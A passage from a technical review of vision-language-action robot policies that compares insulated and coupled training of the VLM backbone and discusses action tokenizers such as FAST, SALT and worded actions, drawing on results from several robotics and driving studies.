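OpenVLA-OFT, which passes gradients from its continuous loss directly into the backbone, scores almost nine points higher on LIBERO's long tasks. If this coupling ruins a backbone, the damage doesn't show up on LIBERO, which is a weak test of instruction following.

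The largest effect in the paper is on training speed. On table bussing with the generalist model, π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps as the insulated model to reach a similar score, about 1.2 million against 160,000. Predicting actions in both forms adds about 20 percent to training compute, so the 160,000 steps take roughly as much compute as 192,000 ordinary ones, less than a sixth of π0's total. The speed-up may come entirely from the action tokens, so the comparison doesn't support *FineART*'s claim that it is a benefit of insulating the backbone. π0 with FAST tokens, which has no expert and so nothing to insulate, learned just as fast, and the published curves cover only these three models, not the coupled version of the recipe.

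### Removing the stop-gradient or the web data

The team trained versions without the stop-gradient, without the web data and without either. The most informative test used objects that the wheeled robot had never seen in training. The robot had to move a named object from a kitchen counter into an open drawer, and the team recorded how often it followed the command and how often it finished the task. Black and colleagues had defined the first measure in the π0.5 paper as how often the robot selects the named object.

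Web data made the biggest difference for unfamiliar objects. The stop-gradient helped significantly when there was no web data, but the coupled model also followed instructions well when web data was included. On table bussing with the generalist model, removing web data hurt instruction following most in the coupled version, while the insulated version lost only a little task completion. Even with web data, the coupled generalist completed less of the task than the insulated one.

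For instruction following, the two protections look like partial substitutes. Driess and colleagues conclude much the same when they credit the stopped gradient, web co-training, or both. This fits the idea that both protections counteract the same damage. It would also fit a simpler explanation, in which web data teaches the policy more object names and the stop-gradient makes the expert rely on whatever the backbone already represents well.

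*FineART* later ran a cleaner two-by-two test with a different source of text. It trained its policy with and without insulation, and with and without learning to predict the next step of a task in words. Each of the four versions made 25 attempts at each of six two-armed tasks.

| Average success, percent | Insulated | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| With next-step text | 28.0 | 24.7 |
| Without next-step text | 26.0 | 17.3 |

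Insulation added 3.3 points when the backbone had a text loss and 8.7 when it had none, the same pattern Driess and colleagues saw with web data. Each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so neither gap is conclusive by itself. These runs started from the released π0.5 weights, whose expert had already been trained, so if the benefit is real, a randomly initialized expert can't be the only reason for it.

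Driess and colleagues have separate evidence that new, randomly initialized weights cause problems. They adapted Transfusion, in which the backbone itself denoises the actions, so the only new weights are small projections in and out of the network. Its flow-matching loss trains the whole backbone, yet it followed instructions on table bussing better than π0 did. Their version of OpenVLA-OFT, whose action loss also trains the backbone, followed instructions well but had the lowest overall score. Evidently, a continuous-action loss can train a backbone directly without making the robot ignore instructions.

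In other ablations, simple binned tokens trained the backbone less effectively than FAST tokens but still beat training on continuous actions alone. Keeping only every fifth binned token worked better than keeping them all. The new recipe performed about the same whether it received joint positions as text or as continuous numbers. π0 did worse than the new recipe with either format, so the format doesn't explain the gap.

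### Why not freeze the backbone?

Driess and colleagues tried freezing all the pretrained weights and having the expert learn to use them unchanged, but they report 0 percent performance. They conclude that the VLM's representations, which were not trained for robot control, don't contain enough information for the expert to control the robot.

That claim is too strong in general, because some designs work with a frozen backbone. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-Adapter*, tested three designs on LIBERO's long tasks with frozen backbones. OpenVLA-OFT, which uses only the last layer's output, succeeded in 0.0 percent of trials, and SmolVLA succeeded in 77.0 percent. Their own design reached 86.4 percent, compared with 95.0 percent when they also fine-tuned the backbone. Its policy network uses the outputs of every layer, along with those of a set of learned query vectors inserted into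 the backbone's input. Training adjusts these vectors by passing gradients through the frozen layers, so they can learn to gather useful information for the policy without changing the pretrained weights.

The two results are compatible, since folding a shirt with real arms is harder than most LIBERO tasks. Reading more layers can't explain the difference by itself, because π0's expert also reads every layer and still scored zero with a frozen backbone. The learned queries or the difficulty of the tasks may matter. A zero from one design doesn't establish that the information is missing from the backbone, since it may be there in a form that this expert failed to use.

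Driess and colleagues conclude from this failure that, in their recipe, blocking the expert's gradient makes sense if and only if the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. Otherwise no loss trains the keys and values to carry the information the expert needs, as in the toy network with $w = 0$. In the full recipe, the loss on the FAST tokens does this. The condition is plausible, but their only evidence for it is the frozen backbone, which also lacks the web and text losses. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* points out that Driess and colleagues never tested the stop-gradient with the web data kept and the FAST tokens removed. Some later experiments, including that paper's own, get better robot control by letting the expert's gradient through.

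Under this condition, even an insulated backbone has to change until its internal states carry enough information to infer the action, so anyone hoping to read the backbone can't assume that insulation leaves it unchanged.

### Was the VLM's knowledge preserved?

The paper's title refers to insulated knowledge, and Physical Intelligence describes its method as attaching an expert to a VLM without losing what the VLM learned from the web. The team measured task scores, how often the robot followed the command, training steps and time to completion. The paper reports no analysis of hidden states, such as a probe, logit lens or CKA comparison with the original PaliGemma. It also doesn't report how well the trained models answer questions about pictures, which would have been easy to check because the training data include VQAv2, a standard set of such questions.

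Driess and colleagues infer from behaviour that the model's knowledge was preserved. They reason that a VLM is good at processing language but π0 ignores commands, so the action expert's gradients must have damaged that ability, and a model that follows commands must have kept it. They mark part of this as conjecture, with "presumably" and "we hypothesize", but in their discussion section they treat the loss of pretrained knowledge as established.

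Both steps of the inference can fail. Jiang and colleagues' probes showed that a robot can ignore a word that its backbone still represents. Driess and colleagues' insulated model also sometimes ignores instructions, which they attribute to correlations in the training data. If people always clear the plate first, the picture alone predicts the next movement. A coupled expert might learn that shortcut without erasing anything from the backbone.

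A robot that fetches the spoon on request shows that the word "spoon" influences what the action expert reads from the backbone. That influence could run through directions that decode to words, to action tokens or to neither. Better instruction following is some reason to expect that more of the VLM's semantics survived. The strongest evidence for this is the comparison on unseen objects, because the robot data couldn't have taught those names. However, better instruction following is only weak evidence about the form in which the semantics survived.

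Driess and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025 and released model weights, so other researchers can study the model's internals. To isolate the effect of the stop-gradient, those researchers would also need a coupled model trained on the same data for the same number of steps.

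## What do discrete action tokens teach the backbone?

The insulated backbone of Driess and colleagues learns about movement by predicting FAST tokens, so the tokenizer, which turns movement into symbols, determines the form of the motor information it receives. The same is true in *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026), where the backbone passes only discrete tokens to a frozen action decoder.

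### Binning and FAST on a short movement

For example, a chunk might contain four commands, each giving the arm's forward and sideways speed, scaled so that nearly all the training data lie between −1 and 1. The arm speeds up as it moves forward (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), while its sideways speed stays at −0.1.

Binning divides the range into 256 equal bins and replaces each value with its bin number, one time step after another. This gives eight tokens, half of which are the same: 153, 115, 179, 115, 204, 115, 230, 115.

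FAST first applies a discrete cosine transform to each dimension, which Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, write as

$$\hat{A}_{k} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} A_{t} \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{H}\Big(t+\frac{1}{2}\Big)k\right)$$

where $H$ is the number of time steps. The coefficient for $k=0$ is the sum of the commands, and higher values of $k$ pick up faster changes. FAST then multiplies the coefficients by 10 and rounds them.

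| | Forward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |
| Coefficients | 2.00, −0.63, 0.00, −0.04 | −0.40, 0, 0, 0 |
| Scaled and rounded | 20, −6, 0, 0 | −4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Decoded again | 0.22, 0.39, 0.61, 0.78 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |

Next, FAST orders the integers from lowest to highest frequency: 20, −4, −6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Byte-pair encoding, a standard way of building text vocabularies, then merges common sequences into single tokens. If it has merged the run of five zeros, this chunk takes four tokens.

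FAST reduces the number of tokens more at higher control rates. According to *FAST*, one second of movement in BridgeV2, a dataset recorded at 5 commands per second, takes 35 tokens with binning and 20 with FAST. One second of shirt folding, with two arms at 50 commands per second, takes 700 tokens with binning and 53 with FAST.

The information needed to predict action tokens matters more than the number of tokens. At high control rates, each command barely differs from the one before, so a network can get a low loss on binned tokens by copying the previous command. The FAST paper demonstrated this with a small transformer trained to predict a smooth curve through four given points. With binned tokens, the transformer did well when each curve had few samples, but repeated its first value when there were many. On real robots, policies trained on binned tokens made no progress at table bussing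 or shirt folding. Driess and colleagues found, however, that such tokens still help as an extra training target alongside an action expert.

A good tokenizer removes this shortcut, so the backbone has to predict the movement from the image and the instruction. Training with a good tokenizer should therefore put more motor information into the backbone than training with a poor one.

### How the loss reaches the hidden states

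FAST overwrites the least-used tokens in the VLM's vocabulary, so action symbols and words share one unembedding matrix. Let $w_v$ be the matrix row for token $v$, $h$ the final hidden state, $p_v$ the probability of token $v$, and $y$ the correct token. Leaving out the final normalization, the gradients of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = \sum_v p_v w_v - w_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_v} = (p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y])\,h$$

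Training pushes the state towards the row of the correct token and away from the rows of whatever the model predicted instead. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the state (3, 1) read as "left". Add an action token with row (0, −1) and make it the correct answer. The model gives "left" a probability of 0.87 and the action token 0.02, so the gradient on the state is (0.87, 1.10). Moving one full step against it gives (2.13, −0.10). The score for "left" falls from 3 to 2.13, and the score for the action token rises from −1 to 0.10. (Real training changes the weights that produce the state, not the state itself.)

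The unembedding row for "left" also moves away from the state, so the policy's unembedding matrix may differ from the original VLM's, and a lens could give different readings depending on which matrix it uses. The competition between words and action tokens should fade quickly, because once the model has learned that action tokens follow a robot instruction, words get almost no probability at those positions and therefore almost no gradient. From then on, the loss mostly sorts states along the directions of the action tokens, without directly suppressing or maintaining the words.

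This pressure also applies only at positions where the model predicts a token. Among the image and instruction positions, only the one that predicts the first token has such a target. The action-token loss shapes the others indirectly, through the keys and values that later positions attend to, much as the expert's loss would in a coupled model. So there is strong reason to expect motor content in the vocabulary at action-token positions, but much weaker reason at the positions that represent the scene.

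### Reading movement through the vocabulary

At an action-token position, a logit lens on the last layers should return action tokens, because the loss trains the states there to produce them. Earlier layers are harder to predict, although neurons that promote action tokens turn up in every layer of some policies. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes logit-lens work in which the middle layers of multilingual models used an English-centred concept space and the last layers converted the result to the target language. If a backbone processes action tokens like a foreign language, its middle layers could still hold "left" in a readable form. The comparison is imperfect, because the same thought can be expressed in English and French, but a FAST token may encode a detail of timing that no word describes.

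A correctly decoded action token is hard to interpret by itself because its meaning depends on its position. In the example, −4 in second place means that the arm drifts sideways, but in third place it would mean that the arm speeds up as it moves forward.

Chan and Kao showed that complete token sequences have a clear motor meaning. They took π0 with FAST tokens, placed four blocks around a bowl, and asked for "the block" without saying which. Then they replaced the first tokens of each chunk with tokens for a push in one direction and let the policy generate the rest. With one replaced token, the robot fetched the block in that direction in 38 percent of trials, and with two it did so in every trial. Replacing later tokens, which encode finer detail, had less effect. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, where raising the first coefficient from 20 to 24 adds 0.1 to every forward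 command.

In another test, the policy always picked the wrong object when told to fetch the green cube or the blue rectangular block. Replacing fewer than a quarter of the tokens to steer it towards the correct object raised success from 0 to 100 percent on both commands. The injected tokens encoded only a direction, not colour or shape. The experiment changes outputs, so it doesn't show what can be decoded from the hidden states.

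A more practical obstacle is that an insulated model's backbone generates no FAST tokens while the robot is operating. A monitor could make it generate them, but the action expert would not necessarily carry out the movement they describe. The action lens of Jiang and colleagues avoids this problem, but it returns motion rather than words.

### Tokens that preserve verbs

*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the link between movement and language tokenizers lose. The study took 27,271 BridgeV2 recordings, each with a free-form instruction, and trained classifiers to predict the instruction's verb from the movement alone. The continuous movement carried 1.26 of the 2.72 bits needed to identify the verb. Tokens from binning, FAST and a standard learned tokenizer all carried less, and stronger compression generally lost more.

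Their alternative, SALT, is a learned tokenizer. Its encoder turns each chunk of eight time steps into seven codes from a learned list, and its decoder reconstructs the movement from them. During training, a frozen VLM also receives the vectors for all the codes in a recording and generates the instruction from them. The gradient from the VLM's errors passes back into the tokenizer, so movements with similar descriptions tend to get similar codes. For one code, 98 percent of the chunks that used it came from recordings labelled "flip".

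The team then trained three robot policies on BridgeV2, each built on a language model with half a billion parameters. Over 96 simulated trials, the policy with SALT succeeded 71.9 percent of the time, compared with 42.7 percent for the same tokenizer without the language goal and 31.2 percent for FAST. The comparison between the first two policies is cleaner because they differ only in the language goal. FAST scored 46.9 percent on the same four tasks in *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization*, so its result depends heavily on the setup.

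Li and colleagues also examined the input vectors that each trained policy had learned for its action tokens. They froze these vectors and trained a classifier to recover the verb from them. On a scale that weights rare and common verbs equally, SALT scored 43.7, the standard learned tokenizer 38.3 and FAST 36.3. The vectors come before the first layer, so the result is not evidence about the hidden states that follow. The team did not test whether the policies could still answer questions.

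SALT codes are still arbitrary symbols, so a lens would print a code number instead of "flip". But someone could compile a dictionary from codes to verbs, at least for the specialised codes. A language-based monitor could use that dictionary, whereas FAST tokens give it only trajectories.

### Actions written as text

*VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) needs no action tokens. It prompts a three-billion-parameter VLM to write each command as ordinary integers, for example from 0 to 1,000, and fine-tunes all of the VLM's weights on robot data. Training hides random characters of the answer so that the model has to use the visual input instead of continuing a number pattern. The model averaged 94.7 percent on LIBERO without large-scale robot pretraining, while the insulated model averaged 94.3 percent with it. On a real arm, VLA-0 beat SmolVLA by 12.5 points.

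Keeping the vocabulary unchanged doesn't make VLA-0 readable, because its integers are as ambiguous in a lens as RT-2's. Goyal and colleagues say their design maintains the VLM's integrity, meaning its architecture and vocabulary. They didn't test the model's remaining language ability or its hidden states.

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, did test language ability. They used Gemini to split BridgeV2 recordings into steps and describe each one. They then trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter VLM, to write a subtask ("move to lid handle"), a rough motion plan in words and finally the commands as decimal numbers. They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. As a control, they trained a second model the same way but replaced the digits 0 to 9 in the commands with ten tokens that Gemma almost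 never uses.

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 before robot training | Digits as text | Digits as rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 68.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 80.6 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

The two versions kept similar scores except on charts, and the team credits LoRA for most of the retention. The text version did better on robots, especially on tasks that needed knowledge from outside the robot data. When asked for the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, the text version succeeded in 60 percent of 30 trials and the control in 30 percent. Scores on visual questions therefore didn't predict whether the policy could use that knowledge to act. The control also differs little from the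 text version, because both learned from subtasks and motion plans written in words. The comparison tests which symbols are used for digits, not whether describing actions in words helps.

In the same study, OpenVLA, which predicts binned tokens, scored 0 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams. The VLM it came from scored 54.6. Random guessing would get some answers right, so the zero suggests that OpenVLA no longer answers in the expected form. We therefore can't infer from this score what the model still represents about diagrams.

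### Do word-like targets keep the internals readable?

*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of training an insulated backbone on actions described in words. It replaces FAST tokens with phrases such as "move forward 5 cm", which software generates from the recorded movement using a template. An action expert whose gradient is blocked from the backbone still produces the actual motion. The paper compares this setup with the same architecture trained on the same data using FAST tokens, numbers written as text, or no action target for the backbone.

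On three robots absent from the training data, the version with phrases succeeded in more than half of trials, about twice the rate of the best alternative. The version with numbers produced almost no movement, so VLA-0's success on LIBERO may not carry over to large, mixed datasets. Using words may not fully explain LAP's advantage, because its phrases give only the net displacement over a chunk, in whole centimetres and degrees, while FAST encodes the path in detail. A control with the same coarse displacements written in arbitrary symbols would separate the effect of words from the effect of coarseness, but the team didn't train one.

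Such targets plausibly also protect the hidden states. Hancock and colleagues found that, before any robot training, Gemma gave much higher probabilities to actions written as language than to actions written in rare tokens. By the gradient formula, a correct token that already has a high probability produces a small update. Phrases also keep the rows for "left" and "forward" in use, so the loss rewards states that decode to those words.

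None of these studies tested that prediction with a logit lens, and most didn't look inside the policy at all.

| Action target | Language ability tested after robot training? | Measurement inside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| FAST tokens, original study | no | none |
| SALT codes | no | verb classifier on input vectors of action tokens |
| VLA-0, numbers as text | no | none |
| Hancock and colleagues, plans and numbers as text | yes, 12 benchmarks | none |
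| LAP, worded movements | no | two-dimensional map of features at action positions |

The map in the last row is a t-SNE plot, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. Zha and colleagues made it from averaged features taken just before the output layer. Features for unfamiliar robots fell among those for familiar ones when the targets were worded, and overlapped with them less when the targets were FAST tokens. This suggests that worded targets make the features depend less on the particular robot, but that could be true even if the features don't decode to words.

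Even if a lens did return "forward", training might have narrowed the word's meaning. LAP describes half of its movements relative to the robot's base and half relative to the robot's hand, and when the hand points at the table, "forward" can mean down. Like decoded FAST tokens, the phrase also omits the movement's purpose. A monitor would still need to find the object in the backbone's states for the image and the instruction, neither of which is a direct training target.

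## Is it better to block the action expert's gradient or let it through?

Zha and colleagues teach the backbone about movement using descriptions in words, and Driess and colleagues use FAST tokens. Both methods work through the backbone's vocabulary, and both use a stop-gradient to keep the action expert's gradient from reaching the backbone. In most later comparisons, letting that gradient through (coupling) improved robot control, but the size of the gain depends on what else trains the backbone and on whether the expert has had any training of its own.

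### The case for each

One reason to block the gradient is that the action expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients push the backbone in arbitrary directions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, add a reason why language might suffer most. A recording with 500 time steps contains 500 image-action pairs but only one instruction, so robot data vary much more in their images than in their instructions. A new expert can therefore lower its loss quickly by predicting the movement from the image alone, and its gradient then trains the backbone to support that shortcut.

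The case for letting the gradient through is that the expert's loss contains information that action tokens lack. The token loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a large one, whereas the flow-matching loss grows with the size of the error. FAST also rounds the movement before the backbone learns from it. If a grasp depends on a few millimetres, the flow-matching loss is better suited to training the backbone to represent them.

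When Driess and colleagues compared blocking the action expert's gradient with letting it through, every model also learned from action tokens. Finding out whether one of these signals can replace the other also requires training models without action tokens.

### A two-by-two test in driving

A team from NVIDIA, Princeton and Stanford did this in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*. The backbone of their driving model is a two-billion-parameter VLM that receives camera images and the car's recent path, and writes a short rationale naming the relevant road users and the intended response. The expert then outputs 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature for the next 6.4 seconds. In the versions with action tokens, the backbone also learns to predict the same 64 pairs as 128 tokens, but it never generates them while driving.

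All four versions learned from questions about images and from written rationales. The text and flow-matching losses had equal weight, and the team scaled the text loss so that removing the action tokens didn't give the remaining words more influence. They repeated the experiment under three schedules, each lasting 300,000 steps:

- Both components train together from the start.
- The VLM trains alone for 100,000 steps before the team adds a new expert.
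- The expert trains for 100,000 steps against a frozen VLM, and then both train together.

The first test measured open-loop error, the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths. With action tokens and joint training from the start, insulation was slightly more accurate than coupling on 1,434 ordinary scenes, and the two were close on 273 unusual ones. Without tokens, coupling had 26 percent less error than insulation on the ordinary scenes and 24 percent less on the unusual ones. Coupling was also more accurate without tokens under the other two training schedules.

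In open-loop testing, an error never affects the model's next input. In the closed-loop test, a simulator moved the car according to the model's output, so small errors could build up. Each version drove 827 scenes five times.

| Mean route progress (0 to 1) | Insulated, tokens | Coupled, tokens | Insulated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
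| VLM first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Expert first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |

When both components trained together from the start, coupling raised progress by 17 percent with action tokens and 41 percent without them. Coupling without tokens did as well as insulation with them (0.601 against 0.600), which supports the idea that the two signals can partly substitute for each other. The VLM-first result supports it too, because a backbone already trained on action tokens for 100,000 steps gained nothing from the expert's gradient. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same VLM-first schedule for laboratory robots, training on FAST tokens first and adding an insulated expert afterwards. The driving results suggest that insulation may do little harm to its performance.

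The schedules are harder to compare with each other because they also differ in the amount of training. The expert received about 197,000 updates when it was trained first but only 97,000 when the VLM was.

Coupled cars were also at fault in collisions more often, which route progress doesn't measure. With tokens and the VLM trained first, coupled cars were at fault in a collision in 11.7 percent of runs, compared with 7.6 percent for insulated cars, over almost the same distance. With the expert trained first, the figures were 9.7 and 6.1 percent. Yet collisions of all kinds were no more common with coupling. The team trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much of any gap comes from chance in training.

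### The same test on robot arms

The NVIDIA team repeated the joint-training experiment in simulation with two robot models, their own rebuild of π0.5 and the open model from *MolmoAct2* (2026). Each version attempted three tasks, such as stacking blocks on a tray, 50 times each and earned partial credit for steps like reaching or lifting an object.

| Mean task progress, percent | π0.5 rebuild | MolmoAct2 |
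|---|---|---|
| Insulated, with FAST tokens | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| Coupled, with FAST tokens | 30.7 | 24.3 |
| Insulated, without tokens | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Coupled, without tokens | 32.9 | 36.5 |

Coupled models, which let the action expert's gradient through to the backbone, did better than insulated ones in all four comparisons. Adding action tokens helped the insulated models, as expected, but the best version of each model was coupled and had no tokens. In MolmoAct2, adding FAST tokens to a coupled model lowered progress by 12 points, so the token loss may sometimes compete with the expert's gradient.

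These scores are low, and the robots rarely finished a whole task. The released MolmoAct2, whose main training used insulation and FAST tokens, reached 32.9 percent after a short adaptation to the same tasks. Its schedule trained the VLM first, so the poor result for insulation with tokens may be partly due to joint training from the start. *MolmoAct2* reports that adding insulation during fine-tuning on LIBERO was only slightly worse than its final recipe. Training the expert alone lowered success more, but the average was still 93.05 percent.

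### Physical robots: Wall-OSS-0.5

The largest reported gain from coupling comes from real robots. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, built a four-billion-parameter VLA around a three-billion-parameter VLM and trained it with

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{action tokens}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

In their setup, the flow-matching loss was about a hundred times smaller than the other two losses, so they weighted those two by 0.01 to bring all three to a similar scale. The training mix was 90% robot data and 10% images with text. They trained four versions for 70,000 steps each and tested them on five tasks.

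| Version | Expert's gradient reaches the backbone | Action tokens | Average task progress, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full co-training | yes | yes | 57.0 |
| Stop-gradient, then co-training | in the second stage | yes | 49.6 |
| Flow-only | yes | no | 36.6 |
| Stop-gradient | no | yes | 31.9 |

The stop-gradient version closely resembles the recipe of Driess and colleagues, and it came last on every task. Its flow-matching loss also fell more slowly and ended higher, which the team interprets as a sign that the action expert had not fitted the data. Since 70,000 steps is short for such a model, more training might have narrowed the gap. Removing the stop-gradient partway through training closed most of the gap, so letting the gradient through still provided much of its benefit late in training.

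The size of the gap is surprising because, after the early phase, the flow-matching loss supplies only about 5 percent of the backbone's update, and most of the rest comes from the token and text losses. Yu and colleagues found that the flow-matching gradient points in broadly the same direction as the action-token gradient, while the text gradient is nearly perpendicular to both. A small but persistent gradient might still add precision that the action tokens lack. They also conclude that all three losses are necessary, but every version in the comparison kept the text loss, so the experiment can't show that the text loss is necessary.

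Action tokens added 20 points to a coupled model in the Wall-OSS-0.5 tests but lowered the scores of both coupled models in NVIDIA's arm tests. The tokenizer is one likely reason. Wall-OSS-0.5 uses a tokenizer trained to match visual features, and replacing it with FAST cut average progress on four tasks from 48.1 to 29.3 percent. The loss weights also differ, so the conflict may come from FAST or from the balance between the losses.

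### Other untrained networks can do harm

Two studies support the worry about random weights, but in both, the harmful gradients come from auxiliary networks that predict something other than the action.

An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring Matters*, added an affordance head to a two-billion-parameter policy. The head predicts a heatmap of where the gripper will next touch something, and a learned connection feeds one of its internal features to the action expert. Average success on LIBERO was 96.2 percent with a stop-gradient between the head and the backbone, and 85.5 percent when the head's gradient reached the backbone. The same policy without the head averaged 93.1 percent. Most of the drop from letting the gradient through was in LIBERO's goal suite, which depends heavily on the instruction. Success there was 62.0 percent, compared with 96.2 percent with the gradient blocked.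 On the object suite, the policy scored 100 percent even without the stop-gradient.

This pattern looks like damage to language ability, consistent with the insulation argument. But the 85.5 percent comes from a preliminary configuration, and each version was trained only once. More importantly, the action expert's gradient trained the backbone in every version, including the best one. That expert also started from random weights, yet the policy without a head still reached 90.6 percent on the goal suite. An untrained network's gradient can evidently hurt instruction following, but this experiment gives no reason to block the action expert's gradient.

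Tu, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *SG-VLA*, saw similar harm in a smaller model for simulated household robots. They attached decoders that predict the robot's location, its joint positions and whether it is holding something. Training the decoders from scratch alongside the backbone lowered average success from 60 to 51 percent. When the team blocked the decoders' gradients for the first three epochs (passes through the data) and let them through for the next seven, success rose to 73 percent, so the same losses helped once the decoders were partly trained.

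Even with its gradient blocked, their flow-matching action head's loss failed to converge while the backbone was still learning from other losses. It converged only after they froze the backbone completely. Insulation protects the backbone from the expert, but the token and auxiliary losses still change the backbone, so the expert has to learn from shifting features. This can't be a general obstacle, because Driess and colleagues trained both parts together successfully.

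Freezing the backbone worked for Tu and colleagues but scored zero for Driess and colleagues, probably because the first backbone had already learned to predict actions and the second had not been trained on robot data. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the frozen backbone with a flow-matching head succeeded in 69 percent of trials, against 73 percent for the same backbone with action tokens, a small difference given 30 episodes per task.

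### Preparing the expert first

If random weights are the problem, engineers can train the expert before connecting it to the backbone. Xu and colleagues first train the expert without instructions, to predict actions from a frozen VLM's image features alone. They then add new layers to the expert, give it access to the language features and train it on the full data. They reason that an expert can't learn to ignore instructions it never receives. The expert prepared this way followed new instructions better, although one could object that the first stage teaches it the visual shortcut directly.

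They tested the idea in a simulated pick-and-place benchmark with four suites, three of which include unseen objects, containers or surroundings. Averaged over the four, success was:

| Average success, percent | Gradient blocked | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Expert from random weights | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Prepared expert | 80.5 | 83.0 |

Preparing the expert added more than 20 points whether or not the gradient was blocked, while letting the gradient through added 4 points or less. On the hardest suite, where both objects and surroundings were unseen, blocking the gradient did slightly better in both rows. The results support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that insulation isn't necessary for generalizing to new instructions. But their blocked versions had no vision-language data and apparently no action-token loss, so blocking the gradient effectively froze the backbone. They did not test Driess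 and colleagues' full recipe in their own architecture.

π0.5 has been used as an outside example of an insulated model, but *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes the original π0.5 as coupled and only a later version as insulated. Comparisons with "π0.5" therefore depend on which weights a team used.

This work inspired the NVIDIA team's expert-first schedule, but that schedule didn't produce the best driving model. The team didn't hide an instruction during the first stage, and following a road depends less on wording than choosing between objects on a table does. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether preparation protects instruction following.

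### Why the results differ

| Study | Loss whose gradient the team blocked | Other action training for the backbone | Unblocked result | Blocked result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, driving | action expert | tokens | 0.703 | 0.600 |
| Same study, without tokens | action expert | none | 0.601 | 0.425 |
| Yu and colleagues | action expert | tokens | 57.0% | 31.9% |
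| Xu and colleagues, prepared expert | action expert | none | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| *FineART*, with next-step text | action expert | tokens | 24.7% | 28.0% |
| An and colleagues | affordance head | action expert's loss | 85.5% | 96.2% |
| Tu and colleagues | auxiliary decoders, at first only | tokens | 51% | 73% |

The last two rows concern auxiliary losses. A policy can succeed without a heatmap, so blocking the heatmap's gradient removes interference and does little harm. But the action expert's loss directly measures what the robot has to do, so blocking its gradient removes useful information along with any noise.

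The backbone's starting point matters too. *FineART* started from weights that included an already trained action expert, so its backbone probably had less to gain from the expert's gradient than one with no robot training. Yu and colleagues started from an ordinary VLM, which had much more to learn.

The tests also measure different abilities. Driess and colleagues found the clearest benefit from insulation when a robot trained without web data had to follow instructions about unfamiliar objects. The NVIDIA team's arm tests used one fixed instruction per scene, so a policy could score well while ignoring the instruction. An insulated model might follow instructions better but still score lower on such tests because its action expert moves the arm less precisely.

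Developers continue to use both approaches. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) keeps the expert's gradient so that written reasoning and action can adapt to each other. Other developers use gradient projection, which removes only part of the gradient.

### Effects on the model's language

The NVIDIA team also checked whether coupling made the driving model's written rationales worse. A trained classifier compared each rationale with a reference and passed or failed it. These are the pass rates on ordinary scenes:

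| Rationales that passed, percent | Insulated, tokens | Coupled, tokens | Insulated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 64.7 | 64.9 | 56.6 | 63.5 |
| VLM first | 63.9 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 61.3 |
| Expert first | 64.4 | 64.9 | 62.0 | 61.2 |

With tokens, insulation made almost no difference. The one large gap favours coupling, with a pass rate of 63.5 percent against 56.6 percent for insulation, but it may not come from the gradient. No loss on future actions reached the backbone in any of the three insulated models without tokens, yet their pass rates ranged from 56.6 to 63.0 percent. That spread must come from the schedule or chance in training, which could also explain the gap. On unusual scenes, insulation was ahead by as much as 7 points in one comparison and slightly behind in others, with wide margins of error.

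Yu and colleagues likewise found that their four versions answered image questions about equally well, with the stop-gradient version marginally ahead. Their finished model, which lets the expert's gradient through, did lose general ability. It scored 44.2 percent on RealWorldQA, down from 59.2 percent for the original VLM, although it became better at locating objects in the robot's camera view. The comparison of the four versions suggests that the expert's gradient isn't the main cause of that decline. In pilot runs, the action-token loss, which an insulated backbone still receives in full, could substantially lower scores on image questions when the training mix contained too few questions about robot scenes.

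All of these models kept a text loss, and all were tested on their finished answers. A backbone can keep answering in words at its text positions while representing movement differently at the positions the expert reads. No study in the table reports a logit-lens or probe comparison between its coupled and insulated backbones.

The model with the higher task success could even be the less readable one. The best version in both of NVIDIA's arm tests was coupled and had no action tokens, so everything its backbone learned about movement came from a loss that bypasses the vocabulary. Finding out whether motor codes form in that backbone requires measuring its hidden states, because a higher block-stacking score isn't evidence either way.

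## Does co-training on web data preserve the internals or only the answers?

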